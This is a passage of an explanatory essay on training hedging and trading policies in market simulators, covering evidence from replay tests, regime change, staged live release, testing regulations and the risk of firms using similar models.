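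Colombi and colleagues fitted the Heston model to option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018. They generated 360,000 episodes from these fits and trained a policy on them with PPO, charging 0.01% to trade the index and 1% to trade the option. The simulated prices have no drift, so the policy couldn't learn to bet on a trend. The policy receives only prices, its own holdings and the time to expiry, not the Heston model's hidden variance, so it can run on real data without changes.

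The test used 1,193 recorded episodes in 15 separate 60-day windows from 2019 to 2022. The table gives the standard deviation of the final profit or loss as a percentage of the starting index level.

| Year | Windows | Policy | Delta-vega rule | Delta rule (index only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 0.306 | 0.381 | 0.377 |
| 2020 | 4 | 0.718 | 1.032 | 2.182 |
| 2021 | 4 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
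| 2022 | 3 | 0.458 | 0.365 | 0.319 |
| All | 15 | 0.484 | 0.560 | 1.174 |

Overall, the policy's standard deviation was 14% lower than the delta-vega rule's, compared with 17% lower in the simulator, so the policy kept most of its advantage. The two hedges cost about the same. But the advantage came mainly from 2020, the year of the pandemic crash. Over the other three years combined, the policy's standard deviation was about 12% higher than the rule's.

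The policy held more of the second call than the rule did, an average of 0.77 units against 0.70, and less of the index. In the simulator, it held 0.76 units of the call. In the Heston model, variance returns to a long-run level, so a sudden rise in variance affects short-dated options more than long-dated ones. If it raises the sold option's implied volatility by 2 points and the longer-dated option's by 1.5, the hedger needs a third more of the longer-dated option than if both had risen equally. The policy held less of the call than the Heston model's own hedge, which held 0.96 units, probably because trading options is expensive.

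In 2020, the policy held 20% more of the second call than the rule did. If both volatilities rise equally in the real market, those extra options are a bet on rising volatility, which would have made money that year. The test therefore can't show whether the policy hedged better or was lucky with that bet.

Fifteen windows are also too few for a firm conclusion, as Colombi and colleagues acknowledge. If the policy's results and the rule's have a correlation of 0.9, and each window counts as one result, the 14% difference is about 1.3 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take about 36 windows, or more than eight years of data.

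The simulator is a calibrated formula with five parameters, not a neural network. Its errors are smooth, and a developer can work out their direction in advance, as with the extra options here. A neural simulator can have isolated errors in rare states, which give a policy more to exploit. The experiment shows that a hedge trained in a simulator can work on real prices, but not that one trained in a learned simulator would transfer as well.

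### Training on recorded data instead

*Empirical deep hedging* (Mikkilä and Kanniainen, 2023) compared the two approaches directly. One agent trained on hourly S&P 500 option data from 2006 to 2011, and another in a Heston model fitted to 2012 data. Both hedged over five-day episodes using only the index, and the final test used data from 2013.

In the simulator, the Heston-trained agent's results had a standard deviation 11% to 12% below that of delta hedging. On the 2013 data, it was only 1% to 2% below, compared with 7% to 9% for the agent trained on real data. Mikkilä and Kanniainen conclude that training on real data works better. However, the real-data agent also learned from a longer period, which included the 2008 crisis, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of years. The test covers a single year, and the simulated options differed somewhat from the real ones.

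Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*. They trained the same algorithm in five markets and tested every agent on recorded data from 2018 to 2023. Each agent hedged a changing portfolio of client options in 40-day episodes. The table shows how much each agent reduced the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes, compared with delta hedging.

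| Training market | Reduction in worst losses |
|---|---|
| Recorded prices and option quotes, 1996–2017 | 3.3% |
| Recorded prices, options valued by Black-Scholes | 1.9% |
| SABR, a formula with random volatility | 1.1% |
| Constant volatility from the training period | −1.0% |
| Constant volatility from the test period | 0.0% |

In the last row, the agent only matched delta hedging even though its simulator had information that no real developer would have. Getting the average level of volatility right was therefore not enough to beat delta hedging.

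Part of the winning agent's improvement came from betting on falling prices by keeping a net short position in every type of market. In volatile falling markets, this cut its worst losses by 8.9%, but in rising markets it increased them by 7% to 10%. A fixed short position, chosen on the training data, achieved a little under half of the overall improvement. When Chen and colleagues accounted for all the test windows coming from one market history, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

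Neither study included a learned simulator. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Cont and Vuletić, as described by Colombi and colleagues. It used a generative model to simulate the index and its option prices together, then calculated the hedge with the lowest risk across the simulated outcomes. On later S&P 500 option data, this method matched or beat delta and delta-vega hedging. However, it recalculated the hedge at each date instead of training a policy, which leaves less opportunity to learn the simulator's errors. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* did train a policy in a statistical model of index returns and option prices, and reports that the policy beat standard hedges on historical data from 1996 to 2020.

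*Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) trained hedges on several generators of synthetic prices and tested them on real data. More realistic generators did not consistently produce better hedges, and the ranking of generators changed with the type of hedging strategy and the task. The paper explains this with a bound like the earlier one on the loss from training in an imperfect simulator. The trained hedge's risk exceeds that of the best available hedge by at most the error from imperfect training plus twice the simulator's largest error in the risk of any available hedge. The simulator therefore only has to get the risk of the available hedges right, and matching summary statistics doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a price moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. A simulator that leaves the price unchanged three-quarters of the time, and otherwise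 moves it up or down by 2 with equal probability, has the same mean and variance. For a call struck at the starting price, half a share is a perfect hedge in the real market but leaves considerable risk in the simulator. The bound also implies that a less realistic simulator can do better if it makes a good hedge easier to learn.

Recorded data is therefore hard to beat, at least for hedging an index with many years of option prices. A simulator is more likely to improve on it when records are short or the task depends on how the market reacts to the agent's trades.

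### Recorded data and live trading

All these tests are replays, so the market can't react to the policy, and the researchers choose the trading costs. Colombi and colleagues charged 1% for each option trade, but the actual cost of crossing half the bid-ask spread averaged 1.94% in 2020. At that rate, each of the two-instrument hedges would have cost about 0.06% of the index level more that year, which barely affects the comparison. A policy that trades more often could lose all its profit to the higher trading cost. Live trading also brings delays, rejected orders and partial fills.

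There appear to be no public live results for a policy trained in a learned simulator. Firms with such results have good reason to keep them private. *Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks such as JP Morgan have experimented with deep hedging. Its subtitle mentions a 30% shortfall against conventional hedging, but that figure comes from a study's simulations, not live trading.

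*OOM-RL* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports live trading, but by a system that language models helped to build, not by a policy trained in a simulator. The system's early strategy traded Chinese shares daily, with a yearly turnover of 67 times its capital, and made large profits in simulation. In live trading, each purchase or sale cost an average of 0.08% of its value, which adds up to 5.4% of capital a year, or twice that if the turnover figure counts only purchases. Liu and Chen say these costs eliminated the simulated profit, and they switched to weekly trading.

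The later system reached an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.06 over 94 trading days. Over such a short period, the ratio has a standard error of about 1.6, so the result is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. Liu and Chen warn against treating it as evidence of lasting skill. Their figures are self-reported, but the cost figure is still useful because it shows how a small error in simulated costs can wipe out the profit of a strategy that trades often.

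### When the market changes

A regime is a period in which the market behaves in roughly the same way, for example with similar volatility and a similar relation between share and option prices. Data from one regime give a simulator no evidence about events that didn't happen in it. If a certain kind of crisis occurs once in 20 years on average, there is a 61% chance that a ten-year record contains none. Even if a ten-year record contains no such crisis, it is still compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of one every three or four years.

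A formula can sometimes extrapolate further than a neural network. The Heston fits from 2018 started with volatilities of at most 32%, but the equations allow volatility to rise far above that during a rollout. Wiese and Murray's simulator can't generate values outside its initial range. However, extrapolating with a formula still means assuming what a crisis looks like.

Training on real data doesn't solve the problem either. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* trained agents on data that ended two years earlier and used the year in between to choose a version. The agents held calls and hedged them by shorting the index, usually by less than the Black-Scholes amount. A smaller short position can be enough because volatility usually rises when the index falls, which supports the price of the call.

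Suppose the formula implies that a call loses 0.50 when the index falls by 1, but higher volatility typically adds back 0.10. The best short position is then 0.40 of the index instead of 0.50. If volatility stops responding to the index, a policy that still sells 0.40 leaves a fifth of the risk unhedged. Roughly this happened in 2023, when the link was unusually weak and the smaller hedge increased the variance of the results. In 2022, the agents lost on adverse days, even though the smaller hedge had helped in most earlier years.

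Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, argue that simulators trained on observed orders limit an agent's ability to adapt to unseen regimes. They instead write by hand a market whose drift, spread and volatility change during the day. A developer can combine the two approaches by adding hand-written crises to a learned simulator. The developer chooses how often these crises occur rather than estimating it from data, so they are more useful for finding a policy's weaknesses than for calculating its expected profit.

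Another option is to keep several policies. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* trains market makers against different numbers of competitors, then gives more weight to the policies that have done well recently. This can help when an earlier regime returns, but not when the market enters a new regime that none of the policies suit.

### When to refit and when to stop

Refitting on a shorter, more recent period reduces the influence of outdated data but makes the estimates noisier. Suppose one year of data measures a parameter with standard error $s$, and the true parameter moves randomly by about $d$ a year. Averaging over the last $n$ years gives an error variance of about

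$$\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2 n}{3},$$

which is smallest at $n = \sqrt{3}\,s/d$. If a year of data measures the average spread to within 1%, and the spread changes by about 10% a year, the best period is about two months. For the drift of a share with 20% volatility, if the drift changes by one percentage point a year, it is 35 years. A single refitting schedule for the whole simulator is therefore a poor compromise. The developer can update costs and order flow often while keeping a long history for drift and crashes.

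Refitting the simulator suits gradual changes in events that happen many times a day. It works badly in a sudden crisis, because the new regime has produced little data and the refitted simulator will be unreliable when the risks are greatest. The firm should then cut the policy's positions before studying the simulator. A hedging desk can't stop trading, because the options it has sold remain on its books, so it needs a simple backup that staff have already tested, such as delta hedging with position limits.

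The firm can choose the trigger before trading starts. For example, it can count the days when the return falls outside the range that should contain 99% of simulated daily returns. If the simulator is right, the firm should expect 0.6 such days in 60. If the days are also independent, the probability of four or more is 0.3%. Volatility clusters, so the simulator should calculate each day's range from that day's market state. Otherwise, one turbulent week can set off a false alarm.

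After refitting the simulator, the developer has to repeat the drift, impact and exploitation tests and retrain the policy, because the new version has new errors.

### A staged release

A firm can limit the cost of a mistake by giving the policy access to the market in stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow trading: the policy receives live data, but the firm sends none of its orders | Data faults, delays, trades unlike those in the simulator | Whether orders fill, market impact |
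| Trading at about 1% of the planned size | Fees, rejected orders, fill rates | Impact at full size |
| Raising the size fourfold at a time | How impact grows | Behaviour in a crisis |
| Full size within fixed limits | Total profit and risk | Events that have not yet happened |

At every stage, the firm should compare each order's predicted cost with its actual cost. Suppose the simulator predicts an impact of 10 basis points at full size, but the true impact is 20. Under the square-root law, orders at 1% of full size have a tenth of that impact, so the prediction is 1 basis point and the true impact is 2. If the cost of each order varies by 20 basis points for other reasons, detecting this difference at two standard errors takes 1,600 orders. At 16% of full size, the prediction is 4 basis points and the true impact is 8, so detecting the difference takes only 100 orders. The middle stages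 are therefore the most useful for finding errors in impact, and the firm shouldn't rush them just because the first stage looked fine.

The comparison also helps locate an error. If costs match the prediction but profits are too low, the simulated prices are the more likely problem. If costs are too high, the developer should look first at the simulated fills and the market's response to orders.

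The limits should be in a separate program that the policy can't influence. They usually cover the size and price of each order, the number of orders per minute, the total position and the accumulated loss. Liu and Chen's system stops when it has lost 20% of its initial capital. A loss limit caps the damage but is a poor test of skill. If a firm stops a policy once it has lost one standard deviation of its yearly result, it would stop a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 in about 9% of years, and one with no skill in only 32%.

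### How long live results take to become informative

A Sharpe ratio measured over $T$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. A policy with a true Sharpe ratio $S$ is therefore expected to reach two standard errors above zero when $S\sqrt{T} = 2$, which gives

$$T = \frac{4}{S^2}.$$

After that time, the policy still has only a 50% chance of passing, because its measured result is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. The last column shows how long the firm must wait for an 80% chance.

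| Sharpe ratio | Expected to reach two standard errors | 80% chance of reaching them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

These times apply only if the policy's real ratio matches the one the simulator predicts. If the simulator predicts 3 and the real ratio is 1, the difference of 2 should give the firm evidence against the prediction after about a year. It would still take about four years to show that the policy makes any money at all.

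Few firms will leave a policy unchanged for four years, and each retrained version starts a new record. A firm that retrains every year can instead judge its training procedure by combining the live results of every version, including the ones it withdrew. Because a policy may place hundreds of orders a week, a firm usually learns that its simulator's order costs are wrong long before it learns whether the strategy is profitable.

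### What the rules require of testing

EU Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must run the tests in an environment separate from live trading and check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. It must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of trading venues. Retraining a policy probably counts as a substantial update, so the firm would have to repeat the tests each time.

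For live trading, the regulation also requires the firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately and to have monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds of a problem. Once a year, the firm must review its systems and test them with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Because these tests only check whether the software can handle high volumes, a policy can meet the rules and still lose money if it learned to exploit errors in the simulator's prices or impact.

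The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, monitor their performance and restrict the use of those that perform poorly. The same expectations apply to models from outside suppliers. For a hedge trained in a simulator, a bank should treat the simulator and the policy as two models. A validator who examines only the policy may confirm that it does what it was trained to do but miss that the simulator rewarded the wrong behaviour.

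### Firms with similar models

A policy that passes every test at one firm can still cause problems if many firms use similar policies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act in the same way under stress, amplifying price falls. It also raised the possibility that models learn to profit from stress and act to make it more likely. Neither warning is a finding about a past crisis.

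Learned simulators could add to the first risk. Training a large order-level model is expensive, so several firms may use the same public one, and their policies could learn to exploit the same errors. Suppose a policy sells 1% of a day's volume after a sharp fall in a share with a daily volatility of 2%. With the measured amplitude of 0.5, the square-root law gives a price impact of 0.1%. If ten firms with similar policies all sell at once, they sell 10% of the day's volume and move the price by 0.32%. Each firm then faces more than three times the impact it tested for, and the larger fall may trigger further selling.

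A firm can't learn from a small live trial how much the price would move if many firms with similar policies sold at once, because the other firms may not be selling at the time. It can run several copies of its own policy together in an order-level simulator and measure how much their combined trades move the price, but it still won't know how many competitors use similar policies. Supervisors are better placed to find out, since they can ask many firms which models and data they use.
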